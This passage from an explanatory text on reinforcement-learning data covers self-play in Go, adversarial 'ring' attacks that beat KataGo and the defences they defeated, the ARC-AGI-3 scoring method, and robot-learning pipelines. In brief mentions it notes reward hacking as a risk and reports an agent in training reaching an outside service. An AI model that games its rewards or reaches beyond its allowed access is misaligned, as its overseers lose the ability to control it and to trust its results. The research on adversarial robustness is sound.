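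The program then picks its move at random, giving higher probabilities to moves that the search tried more often. These search probabilities are usually better than the network's first guess. Suppose the network gives a move a 10% probability, but the positions after it turn out well and the search spends 600 of its 1,600 simulations on it. In the simplest version, the move's search probability is its share of the simulations, 37.5%, and training pushes the network towards that figure.

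The program plays both sides until the game ends. For every position it stores the search probabilities π and the eventual winner *z*, which is 1 or −1. The network, whose own outputs are *p* and *v*, trains to reduce

loss = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p* + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's, and the third penalises large network weights θ. The improved network guides the search in the next round of games, so the data come from the current policy or a recent one. The record includes the assignment probability of every move, but weighting by the inverse of these probabilities cannot supply data on positions that never occurred.

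The first training run produced 4.9 million games in about three days. The program then won all 100 games against AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A second run, with a larger network, produced 29 million games in 40 days. The resulting program won 89 games out of 100 against AlphaGo Master, which had used human data and beaten leading professionals 60–0 online.

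### Recorded human play against self-play

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of strong human players on KGS, an online Go server. It played better than AlphaGo Zero at first, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours, although the network trained on human games remained better at predicting professionals' moves and who would win their games.

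A network that predicts people's moves perfectly also makes their mistakes. Self-play can correct a mistake if the program's copy exploits it. However, a human game record gives the one move somebody chose in each position, while AlphaGo Zero's record gives the result of a search with 1,600 simulations, so some of self-play's advantage may come from the search. To find out how much, researchers could run the same search on positions from human games and train a network on its recommendations.

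Which record is better also depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how professionals respond to an unusual opening should use professionals' games, because self-play may never include that opening, or may continue from it in ways no person would.

What a program learns from millions of games can depend heavily on its network. In another experiment, Silver and colleagues trained four different networks on the same set of AlphaGo Zero's games. Replacing the older arrangement of layers with a newer one raised playing strength by more than 600 Elo points. A 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, and a 600-point lead means winning about 97%. Using one network for both choosing moves and evaluating positions, instead of two, added about 600 more points.

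### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

KataGo, an open-source program, learns in much the same way. It was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained other programs, called adversaries, solely to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022).

Each adversary started with random weights and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, training only on its own turns. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but did not use its weights. An untrained adversary would lose every game against the full program, so the researchers started with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

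The first adversary won by a technicality. It scattered stones through territory that a human would count as KataGo's, and KataGo passed without removing them. The adversary then passed too, ending the game, and under the computer rules KataGo got no points for that territory. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games.

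They trained a second adversary against this corrected version. This adversary leads KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the capture.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,048 | 100% |
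| 4,096 simulations | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million simulations | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million simulations | 50 | 72% |

The first two rows are for KataGo with the passing rule and the last two for KataGo without it. The rule made little difference at 4,096 simulations. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that level of search. More search helps, but with 10 million simulations a single move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer. The last figure is rough, since 36 wins in 50 games are compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 84%.

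Training this adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It otherwise plays poorly and loses to human amateurs. A Go expert on the team studied its games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS, and won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Other people have since used the same attack to beat several other Go programs.

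### How millions of games can miss a position

Suppose a position arises only after four particular moves, and the program plays each of them 1% of the time when it has the chance. A game then reaches the position with probability 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million.

| Source of games | Number of games | Expected visits to the position |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, first run | 4.9 million | 0.05 |
| AlphaGo Zero, second run | 29 million | 0.29 |
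| KataGo's public training run so far | 106 million | 1.1 |
| A test that starts from the position | 1,000 | 1,000 |

AlphaGo Zero's first run would probably miss the position. KataGo's run, which began in November 2020, would reach it about once, and KataGo's training website lists more than five billion rows of training data. A designed test of only 1,000 games starting from the position could estimate the program's win rate there with a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. However, it is hard for the designer to know which position to test.

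An adversary finds such positions by making them more likely. If all four moves are its own and it learns to play each of them 90% of the time, about 66% of its games reach the position. That is 66 million times as often as before, with the same rules and the same KataGo.

Self-play is also unlikely to produce the moves that would expose this kind of error, because both sides use the same network. If the network wrongly rates a ring of stones as safe, the side with the ring is unlikely to defend it and the other side is unlikely to attack it. An agent's own play usually corrects its overestimate of an action, but correcting this error requires an opponent that evaluates the position differently.

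The four moves are an invented example, and nobody can say exactly how rare the real positions are. But a commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a blog post about attempts to fix the problem, gave much the same explanation. He identified himself as a KataGo developer and wrote that self-play explores ordinary fights between groups of stones fairly well, but that rings are too rare for the network to learn them properly.

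### Defences that new attacks broke

Rarity does not seem to be the whole explanation, because KataGo remained vulnerable after its developers added ring positions to the training data. In December 2022, they set 0.08% of self-play games to start from positions in which the attack was already under way. That is 800 games in every million, compared with an expected 0.01 visits in the example above. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 simulations per move. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 simulations per move.

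Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether more of this training would help. A new adversary won 65% of games against a December 2023 version of KataGo that had received more than twice as much of the training and ran 4,096 simulations per move. KataGo's developers added positions from this attack to the training data too. Another adversary, which used a larger ring, still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo ran 65,536 simulations per move.

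The team also tried repeated rounds of attack and defence. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo with 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, then trained the adversary to beat the result. The final KataGo could beat all the adversaries it had trained against. But the adversary from the last round, which trained against this final version, won 42% of games at 65,536 simulations. An adversary from outside these rounds won 81% at 512 simulations, after using less than 5% of the computing power used for the defended program. It won only 4% at 4,096 simulations, so the defence offered some protection.

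Defending against a known attack took few resources and worked well. But each defence worked better against the rings in its training data than against rings of a different size or with different stones inside. Human players hardly notice these differences and find all the variants about equally easy to handle.

### Too few examples, or the wrong kind of network?

A rival explanation is the network's architecture. KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer combined information from neighbouring points on the board. Such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group of stones is safe, and that rule might fail for a ring that stretches across the board.

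To test this, Tseng and colleagues built a Go program with a vision transformer, a network in which each part of the board can directly use information from every other part. They trained it only on games it played against itself. An adversary still beat it with rings in 78% of games at 65,536 simulations. The weakness therefore doesn't require a convolutional network, and the researchers named self-play as a likely remaining cause.

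However, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, found the same weakness in a network that had never trained on self-play. They trained two networks on a million games by strong human players. In a test built from 24 of the original adversary's games, the attack succeeded 70% of the time against the convolutional network and 24% against one that combined convolutional and transformer layers. Because both networks trained on the same games, the difference must come from the networks themselves. The convolutional network's weakness is also evidence against blaming self-play alone, but the rarity of these positions could still explain it if human players also seldom build such rings.

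The improvement from 70% to 24% may overstate how secure the combined network is, because Ju and colleagues used an adversary that had trained against KataGo. The same adversary won only 2.5% of games against Tseng and colleagues' transformer at 512 simulations, but a version adapted to the transformer won most of its games. A fair comparison would train a new adversary against each network.

The best explanation is that rings almost never come up unless someone aims for them, and that networks generalise poorly, learning less from each example than people do. The KataGo developer takes this view. He points out that the variety of possible rings is almost endless, and that the network doesn't apply what it has learned about ordinary fights to them.

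Another weakness, which doesn't involve rings, supports this explanation. Tseng and colleagues found an adversary that gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly and then wins because of the superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier board position. The adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 simulations. The network receives information about which moves the rule forbids, but KataGo's developer found that the network's predictions in these positions stayed the same when he changed the version of the rule. The training data cover the rule, and the shape is fairly common, but the two hardly ever combine in a way that changes who wins. The network could therefore ignore the rule and still predict nearly every training example correctly.

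KataGo's developers switched its self-play to transformer networks in August 2026. These networks are stronger for the same amount of computing, but Tseng and colleagues' results are a good reason not to assume they resist rings.

### What a program's win rate against itself shows

A program wins half its games against an exact copy of itself, however well or badly it plays, so developers measure progress against older versions. A new version that wins 75% of games against the last one gains about 200 Elo points, and hundreds of such steps can add up to a very high rating. The rating is good evidence that the program has improved against opponents like its predecessors.

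Predicting results against other opponents requires assuming that strength is transitive, meaning that a player who beats a strong opponent also beats anyone that opponent beats. The ring adversary is a counterexample. It beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to amateurs. KataGo's developers warn on their website that its ratings may be slightly inflated because its networks play only each other, although they mix different versions to limit such circular results.

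Even a huge number of games between versions doesn't help much here. Suppose none of KataGo's 2.1 million rating games had contained a certain losing position. An analyst could conclude, with 95% confidence, that it comes up in fewer than about 1.4 of every million games between KataGo networks. An opponent who aims for it might still reach it in most games. The win rate measures average performance over the positions these networks reach, so it can miss the worst case that an adversary looks for.

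A player can win consistently without playing perfectly. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) recounts Zhou and Riis's argument that programs trained this way can become champions without becoming true experts, especially in games where perfect play depends on a hidden overall pattern. The paper also cites evidence that starting every self-play game from the opening position may give a program too little training on important later positions.

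Strong human opponents are another useful check, because ratings based on games between programs cannot show how large a head start a professional needs. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one with a two-stone head start. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that some analysts had thought he might need six stones. He had studied KataGo for months, and in the deciding game he concentrated on territory and avoided aggressive fighting, which does not sound like a ring attack. Three games are not much evidence, though. A player with a 30% chance in each game would win at least two of three about 22% of the time, and Shin himself said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones.

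### AlphaStar's league and other mixed sources of games

Developers can also include adversaries in training from the start. AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the video game StarCraft II, trained in a league of agents. Its main agents played against themselves, earlier versions, and "exploiters" trained to find the main agents' weaknesses. The developers decided who would play whom and what each agent would try to achieve, while the agents chose the moves. The games were therefore partly designed, although nobody specified which positions they should reach.

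Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues suggest that a population of agents might produce a more robust Go program than ordinary self-play. This could take a lot of computing power, since in the nine rounds of attack and defence, finding the attacks took 18 times as much as learning to defend against them. Once an exploiter has found one weakness that works, its training gives it little push to find others, so a league may need many exploiters, or must keep restarting them, to find several.

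*AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker program that uses more human design. It learns from games against three groups of opponents: a league of strong versions, a collection of its own past versions, and simple players that the researchers deliberately made flawed, for example too aggressive or too cautious. The flawed players guarantee that the program meets mistakes its developers know about, and its past versions add mistakes that nobody thought to list. Unlike a Go defence, the program is learning to take advantage of weak opponents as well as to hold its own against strong ones.

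### Agents that enter unfamiliar games

General game-playing agents often combine human recordings with their own play. SIMA 2, from Google DeepMind, follows instructions in many three-dimensional virtual worlds. It first learns from recordings of people playing, which show useful behaviour that random actions would rarely produce, and can then practise in new worlds. *SIMA 2* (2025) reports that the agent improved in photorealistic worlds generated by another model, Genie 3, using only experience it generated itself. This practice can show the agent the results of its own mistakes, which human recordings may not include. But some tasks in these worlds lack the clear winner that a game of Go has, so reward hacking is a risk. SIMA 2 also has a fairly short memory, which limits how much it can use from earlier in a session.

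ARC-AGI-3 is a designed test of how well an agent explores. It consists of visual games on a 64 by 64 grid, without instructions, so the player must discover the rules and the goal by acting. The ARC Prize Foundation chose the games and the scoring method, while the agent's actions determine what it sees within each game. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for official evaluations, and 55 private games for a competition. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that new kinds of game are needed because even carefully made fixed datasets lose their value once developers train on data aimed at the test.

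*Schema* (2026) gives the scoring formula. If first-time human play took *h* actions on a level and the agent takes *a*, a completed level earns

min(1.15, (*h* / *a*)²)

Each level is weighted by its number, so level 2 counts twice as much as level 1. In a game with three levels, an agent that completes the first two as efficiently as the human baseline and fails the third scores (1 + 2) / 6, or 50%. If it takes twice as many actions as the baseline on both levels, it scores 12.5%. Using fewer actions than the baseline on one level can make up for using more on another, but the total can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. Every exploratory action counts against the agent, as it does with regret in a bandit, so the agent has to choose actions that reveal a lot.

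Scores have risen quickly. The best model at the release in March 2026 scored about 0.5%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the foundation's standard test software, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The standard figure is the right one for comparing models, because the standard software treats models from all companies alike. The gap of 37 points, with the same model and games, shows how much the software around a model can affect its success in exploring.

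A high score may also reflect skills other than exploration. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five of the public games as text, keeping the logic as similar as possible, and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of all five. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had scored 0.37% on the official test in March. The results aren't directly comparable, since the official score depends on efficiency and the rewritten games lose some spatial puzzles. Still, they suggest that much of the original difficulty lay in interpreting the grid.

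The public games may be a poor test of exploration for another reason. *Explore Before You Solve* (Liew, 2026) claims that simple strategies, such as repeating one action, are enough for all 25. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's own finding that an agent acting at random scored zero, and it does not apply to the semi-private games used for the official scores. But the claim is a good reason to be cautious about results on the public games, including those that developers report for their own agents.

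## Robots that collect their own manipulation data

A Go program can start a new game instantly, and the rules determine who won. A robot that practises folding shirts needs somebody to crumple the shirt again after each attempt, and some way of telling whether the fold was good enough. It works in real time, so it can't make millions of attempts in a few days. These limits affect the data a robot collects as much as its learning algorithm does.

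### Seven arms and 580,000 grasps

In *QT-Opt*, an early large-scale attempt, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) gave seven robot arms the simple task of picking objects out of bins. Each arm had a two-fingered gripper and one camera viewing its bin. At every step, the program chose how to move and turn the gripper, whether to open or close it, and whether to stop. An attempt lasted at most 20 steps. It earned a reward of 1 if the robot ended up holding an object above a certain height, and each step incurred a small penalty.

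Random movements would almost never pick anything up, so the team began with a weak policy that succeeded 15% to 30% of the time. They switched to the learned policy once it succeeded in half its attempts. Over four months and about 800 robot-hours, the arms made 580,000 attempts. Staff changed the objects every four hours during the working day and left the robots alone at night and at weekends.

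| Training data | Success on new objects |
|---|---|
| 320,000 stored grasps | 78% |
| 580,000 stored grasps | 87% |
| 580,000 stored grasps and 28,000 by the current policy | 96% |

Adding 260,000 stored grasps raised the success rate by nine percentage points, and adding the 28,000 grasps collected by the current policy raised it by another nine. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the last stage also involved more training. But Kalashnikov and colleagues explain that the new grasps probably exposed actions whose value the policy had overestimated, which is similar to how Ostrovski and colleagues explained their Atari results.

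The stored grasps worked much better for the robots than another agent's games did for the passive Atari players. One reason may be that the grasps came from many policies. In a simulated version of the task, training on 300,000 steps from a hand-written script led to 20% success, and training on 300,000 steps from a half-trained policy led to 37%. Training on 150,000 steps from each led to 86%, although both sources succeeded in only about 30% of their own attempts. The script mostly moved the gripper down and then up, so its data contained few examples of other moves. The half-trained policy made a wider range of moves, many of them bad.

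Each grasp took about five seconds on average. If each attempt had taken four minutes, as a more useful household task might, 16 robots running day and night would have needed 100 days to make 580,000 attempts. Robots that learn longer tasks therefore usually start from human demonstrations.

### How RECAP uses demonstrations, attempts and corrections

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot movements. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Physical Intelligence trained one to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble cardboard boxes. The training method, RECAP, combines demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and human corrections.

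The model first trains on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot, then on demonstrations of one task. The robot then attempts that task, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure. During some attempts, an expert watches and takes over by remote control when something goes wrong.

A second network, the value function, learns from all this data to predict how many steps remain until the robot succeeds. It treats failed attempts as a very long way from success. Its predictions give each stretch of movement an *advantage*, which measures whether the robot made more progress than expected:

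advantage = steps left before − steps left after − steps taken

Suppose the value function predicts 400 remaining steps, the robot takes 50, and the prediction falls to 320. The advantage is 400 − 320 − 50 = 30, so the robot is 30 steps ahead of the prediction. If the prediction falls only to 380, perhaps because the robot dropped a sleeve, the advantage is −30.

The main model then trains again on all the data, including the failures. A text label marks each action's advantage as positive if it exceeds a threshold and negative otherwise, so the model learns what both good and bad actions look like. Experts' corrections are labeled positive whatever the value function predicts. When the robot is working, the software always gives the model the positive label. The team can repeat the whole process, and they found that retraining from the original general model each time helped prevent drift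 over several rounds.

For T-shirts and shorts, the team ran two rounds of 300 attempts on four robots, without corrections, and the number of garments folded per hour rose by 50%. For boxes, each round had 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections. Hourly output fell after the first round but ended at about twice its starting level. For espresso and more varied laundry, adding the robot's own data more than doubled output and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates were above 90% on everything except the varied laundry.

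The clearest test used a single orange T-shirt. Staff laid it out in a way that often made the earlier model fold it incorrectly. An attempt counted as a success only if the collar faced up at the end. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no corrections or new demonstrations, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. People chose the starting situation and the robot chose the actions, so these data were partly designed, like the Go games that started from ring positions.

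The learning method mattered as well as the data. Amin and colleagues gave the same T-shirt and shorts data to two other learning methods, and neither improved much on the model trained before the robot made its own attempts. One reached a reasonable success rate but worked much more slowly. That method gives little weight to poor actions, whereas RECAP labels them and trains on them.

### One policy for 16 robots

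RECAP collects a batch of attempts and then stops to retrain. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead updated one policy continuously while 16 two-armed robots used it for eight tasks. Four robots did four kinds of shop work, such as restocking shelves and freezers. The other twelve made tea, fruit juice and cocktails or packed shoes into boxes, with each attempt taking three to five minutes.

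Before the robots started, the policy trained on 652.5 hours of stored data.

| Source | Hours |
|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | 336.6 |
| Successful attempts by earlier policies | 88.8 |
| Failed attempts by earlier policies | 39.2 |
| People deliberately exploring ways to fail | 187.9 |

The deliberate failures show the system situations that a careful demonstrator would avoid. They are useful because the system also trains a critic, a network that estimates how good an action is in a given situation, and training it requires examples of bad actions as well as good ones.

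The critic could overestimate rarely seen actions, as the passive Atari agent did, so it judges a situation by recorded actions instead of searching all possible actions for the highest estimate. Suppose the recorded actions have estimated values of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8. Their average, 0.4, doesn't show that one action works well. A second network therefore learns the whole distribution of these values, and the system uses a fairly high point in it, perhaps 0.8. When the distribution is very spread out, the system uses a lower point because the estimates are less certain.

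The robots then worked for four hours, producing about 60 robot-hours of new data. Operators stepped in when necessary. Each training batch was half stored data and half new data. Data from a finished attempt typically became available for training after 41 seconds, and an updated policy typically took 38 seconds to reach a robot.

| Method | Shop tasks | Longer tasks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
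| Demonstrations only | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| RECAP, adapted to eight tasks | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| HG-DAgger, which imitates corrections and successful attempts | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| New system, stored data only | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| New system, after working | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Wang and colleagues misleadingly describe the last figure as an average success rate of 95%. Only the shop tasks were scored by the share of attempts that succeeded. For the longer tasks, evaluators scored each step as 1, 0.5 or 0 and took the average. A robot that completes five of the six steps of making tea but fails to serve it scores 0.83. If each of six steps succeeded independently 91% of the time, the robot would complete all six steps in only 57% of its attempts.

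The comparison with RECAP is also hard to interpret. The adapted version of RECAP trained on demonstrations and about 120 robot-hours of its own attempts, but not on the deliberate failures, so some of the new system's advantage could come from its data. The last two rows are better evidence that working helped, since they compare the same system before and after. How much it improved depended on the critic's design. With a simpler critic that learned a single value for each situation, the score on longer tasks rose only from 0.72 to 0.78.

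### Who decides that an attempt succeeded

Having people judge thousands of a robot's grasp attempts is expensive. Kalashnikov and colleagues automated the judgement by photographing the bin before and after the robot dropped whatever it was holding. If the photographs differed enough, the attempt counted as a success. When the team checked the best policy's 28 recorded failures, they found that three were successful grasps. The photo comparison could miss small objects, which would teach the robot that picking them up earns no reward.

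Correcting those three labels would hardly change the overall success rate of 96%. But checking only the failures misses attempts that the software wrongly recorded as successes. These errors may be more harmful because training makes such attempts more common. A better audit would also have a person check a random sample of recorded successes.

ENPIRE, a system from June 2026, goes further by having coding agents write the success check and run the trials. This could save a lot of work, but it makes an independent audit more important. If an agent writes a check that accepts a shirt folded with its collar underneath, the robot can learn to fold shirts badly, and a person who sees only the rising success rate would not notice.

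Even with a perfect check, the scene still has to be reset. In the grasping task, the robot dropped the object back into the bin. This took little effort, but it affected the measured success rate because easy objects were always available. In another test, run five times, the robot had 30 attempts to empty a bin of 28 objects without putting any back. It succeeded in 88% of its first ten attempts but only 76% of all 30, because the objects that remained were often small or stuck in a corner. It emptied the bin in two of the five runs.

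People who reset a scene can also change the data without meaning to. Someone who always lays a shirt flat in the middle of the table gives the robot no practice with a shirt near the edge. RECAP still relies on people for resets, success labels and corrections, which Amin and colleagues list as a limitation.

### When an operator steps in or a filter removes attempts

An operator who takes over from a robot chooses actions by judgement, as the website editor chose headlines. The operator may react to something the robot's cameras can't see, such as a cup about to fall off the back of the table. The record should therefore show who was in control at each moment.

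Corrections can also distort the value function's estimates. If an operator rescues a robot from trouble, the attempt may still count as a success. The value function may then rate the trouble as minor, which is accurate only while an operator is available. Wang and colleagues found that looking many steps ahead when training the critic worked less well once the robots were online. They suggest this may be because the longer stretches more often mixed the robot's actions with an operator's.

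Human help and filtering can also make a success rate almost meaningless. Suppose a robot makes 100 attempts at folding shirts.

| Garment | Attempts | Robot succeeds alone | Operator helps and it succeeds | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirt | 50 | 45 | 2 | 3 |
| Button-up shirt | 50 | 15 | 20 | 15 |

The robot succeeded alone in 60 of 100 attempts and with an operator's help in another 22. Counting the assisted attempts as successes gives a success rate of 82%, and excluding them gives 60 out of 78, or 77%. The robot's true success rate without an operator is between 60% and 82%, because it might have recovered by itself in some of the 22 assisted attempts. Engineers can find out only by sometimes letting the robot continue without help.

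Suppose the engineer keeps only the 60 clean successes. Their success rate is 100% by construction, so the engineer might instead take the known rates for each garment, 90% for T-shirts and 30% for button-up shirts, and weight them by the mix of garments in the filtered data. Three-quarters of those records are T-shirts, which gives 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 30% = 75%. The robot has not improved. The estimate rose because the filter removed most of the attempts on button-up shirts, including the failures that showed these shirts were difficult.

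This kind of filter can still be reasonable for imitation, since a robot should not copy its failures. But it leaves even a model that only imitates with few examples of the garments it most needs training on. RECAP and the fleet system avoid this problem by keeping failures and learning from them with a value function or critic.

### Choosing demonstrations by crossing factors

People can also plan which situations to demonstrate instead of waiting for the robot to encounter them. The classical approach is a factorial design, which combines every setting of one factor with every setting of another. Suppose a robot tries to pick up each of two objects under two kinds of light, 20 times per combination.

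| | Bright light | Dim light |
|---|---|---|
| Cup | 90% | 80% |
| Towel | 70% | 60% |

All 80 attempts help measure both the effect of light, which is 10 percentage points, and the difference between objects, which is 20. The grid also shows whether the factors interact. Here they don't, so the other three cells would have been enough to predict the result for a towel in dim light: 80 + 70 − 90 = 60. If the true result were 20%, perhaps because the robot can't see the towel's edges in the dark, the prediction would be badly wrong, and only a test of that combination would reveal the error.

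Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Generalizable Robotic Data Flywheel*, use a grid like this to choose demonstrations. For picking up objects, they cross four surface textures with four shapes. They begin with four combinations on the diagonal, such as a transparent cylinder and a shiny rod, so every texture and shape appears once. They train a model on these, test it on the whole grid, and add demonstrations where it does badly. After four rounds, the demonstrations cover seven of the 16 combinations, and the model performs well enough across the grid for the search to stop.

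They then add the object's position and rotation, followed by the surroundings, including the direction of shadows and the colour of the light. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. The 16 kinds of object and 24 arrangements make 384 combinations, and testing each one five times takes 1,920 attempts per round. The team reduced this to 120 by reusing the seven kinds of object from the first stage and sampling among them.

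This design is adaptive, but people perform the actions that enter the training data, unlike in the fleet. They can therefore produce a rare combination whenever the design requires one.

Choosing which demonstrations to collect appears to greatly reduce the number needed. With all the factors varying, models trained on 6,000 to 8,000 chosen demonstrations succeeded in about 85% to 95% of tests. For picking up and placing objects, training on 32,000 demonstrations sampled at random, mostly from common conditions, gave a success rate of only 40%. But the final tests used the same grid that guided the choice of demonstrations, which favours the chosen ones, and a kitchen may vary in ways that the grid doesn't include.

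Testing each combination only five times also makes the measured success rates unreliable. If the true success rate were 60% everywhere, each combination would have about a 9% chance of showing at most one success. One or two of the 16 would probably look like weak spots through bad luck alone, and would tend to do better in the next round even without new demonstrations.

The method also depends on choosing factors that combine in simple ways. Xiao and colleagues give an example of two that don't, a lamp's position and its direction. A lamp on the right that points left lights up the object, and so does a lamp on the left that points right. Recombining these settings gives a lamp on the left that points left, which leaves the object in the dark. Demonstrations with the first two lamps don't prepare a robot to work with an unlit object.

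### Blind comparisons on real robots

A robot's training records don't reliably show which of two policies is better, because the policies may have run on different days, with different operators and shirts to handle. If engineers test the old policy in the morning and the new one in the afternoon, any difference in results may be partly due to the change in daylight.

A designed comparison fixes the starting situations and scoring rules beforehand, then randomises which policy runs at each turn. The people who set up the scene and judge the result don't know which policy is running. Otherwise, someone who hopes the new policy will win might place the shirt slightly better, wait a little longer before stepping in, or score a doubtful fold generously. The Toyota Research Institute used blind, randomised comparisons of policies on real robots in 2025.

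The fleet's longer tasks would suit such a test because an evaluator has to decide whether a step deserves 1 or 0.5. Wang and colleagues used trained evaluators and the same written criteria for every method, but they don't mention hiding which policy was running. The scores may still be right, but small differences between methods are less convincing than the large improvement on the longer tasks.

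Blind testing can't compensate for too few attempts. If two policies truly succeed 80% and 90% of the time, 50 attempts with each give a standard error of about seven percentage points for the difference, so the worse policy could still come out ahead. With 200 attempts each, the standard error falls to about 3.5 points, but at four minutes per attempt the comparison takes nearly 27 robot-hours, almost half the time the fleet spent collecting all its new data.

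### Will robots supply most of their own data?

Wang and colleagues hope for a "data flywheel", in which working robots produce data that improve the policy, and the better policy lets companies deploy more robots. So far, people supply most of the data for long tasks. Even after the fleet had worked for four hours, robots choosing their own actions had produced at most about a quarter of the hours of data available for training.

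The proportions could change quickly if companies sold many robots. A thousand robots working eight hours each would record 8,000 hours a day and match RECAP's tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations within two weeks. But hours are a poor measure of coverage. A thousand robots that restock similar shelves mostly record the same few movements, and as they improve, they produce fewer failures to learn from. If each attempt takes four minutes and 95% succeed, 60 robot-hours contain about 900 attempts and only 45 failures, spread over every task.

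Deliberate exploration could provide more variety, but the robots do little of it. Amin and colleagues describe RECAP's exploration as largely greedy, because new behaviour comes only from the model's randomness and from human corrections. They consider this reasonable when demonstrations have given the robot a sensible starting policy.

The main objection to the flywheel is that a robot must already be fairly good before its own attempts are worth much. If a four-minute task succeeds 1% of the time, the robot gets one success in nearly seven hours. At 50%, it gets one every eight minutes. Customers are also unlikely to accept a robot that fails half the time, and the operators who could rescue it cost money. The robots that most need data are therefore the least able to collect them in ordinary use. Demonstrations can get a robot past this stage, as they did for both RECAP and the fleet,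 but it might need new ones for each task that differs greatly from those it knows.

Simulation could help a robot reach that level without breaking anything. A simulator can reset a scene instantly and detect exactly whether an object is in the gripper. Kalashnikov and colleagues ran up to 1,000 virtual robots at once and completed large experiments within hours. Xiao and colleagues also suggest simulation for exploring more factors, because it allows exact control over properties such as object size.

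However, Kalashnikov and colleagues used simulation only to develop their method, and trained the real robots entirely on real data. They found learning much harder in reality, where objects look more varied and physics is more complicated. The gap is probably wider for shirts, liquids and cardboard, which bend or flow in ways that are hard to model. Engineers who rely on simulation can also choose the wrong method. One change to the way the grasping program estimated values made little difference in simulation, but raised success on real robots from 63% to 81%. This may be because the simulated robots were collecting fresh data while the real ones learned from stored grasps, and not because the simulated physics was inaccurate. A simulation therefore has to reproduce how the robots get their data as well as how objects move.

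## Robots that must avoid damage while they learn

A robot can try again after folding a shirt badly, but a drone may be damaged beyond repair if it crashes. People who design an experiment can leave out actions they already know are harmful, while a learner without that knowledge finds out by trying them. Safe exploration means collecting data by acting while avoiding damage, which requires a way to judge untried actions.

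Methods that work for headlines can be dangerous for robots. Inverse probability weighting requires every option to have some chance of being selected. If a robot took a damaging action with 1% probability at each step, it would have a 95% chance of taking it at least once in 300 steps. But a robot that takes only actions already proven safe learns nothing new. Software agents raise the same problem. The Press Trust of India reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had paused tool-using training of its most capable models that month after an agent in training reached an outside service.

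### Tuning a quadrotor with SafeOpt

A quadrotor is a drone with four rotors. Its controller is a formula that turns measurements into commands, and engineers usually tune the numbers in this formula by hand, through test flights. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, automated the tuning with SafeOpt, an algorithm that Krause and others had published the same year. The controller was

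command = *k*₁ × (position − target) + *k*₂ × velocity

The command is the angle at which the drone should tilt. *k*₁ sets how strongly the drone reacts to being in the wrong place, and *k*₂ damps its movement. In each five-second test, the drone had to move one metre sideways. Its score fell with position error, speed, tilt, rotation and large commands. The team counted a pair of *k*₁ and *k*₂ values as safe if it scored above a threshold slightly below the starting pair's score, since an unstable drone would score much worse.

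SafeOpt is a form of Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of past trials to choose the next one. For every pair of settings, the model gives a predicted score μ and a standard deviation σ, which is small near settings that the drone has already flown. The algorithm then calculates

lower bound = μ − βσ and upper bound = μ + βσ

where β controls how cautious it is. The team used β = 2. An invented example with a threshold of 0 shows how the algorithm picks a flight.

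| Settings | μ | σ | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, already flown | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| B, close to A | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| C, further away | 2.0 | 1.6 | −1.2 | 5.2 |

A common kind of Bayesian optimisation would fly C next because it has the highest upper bound. SafeOpt rules out C because its lower bound is below the threshold. Among the safe settings, it shortlists those that could be the best and those whose results could show that more settings are safe. It then picks the one with the widest gap between its bounds, which is B.

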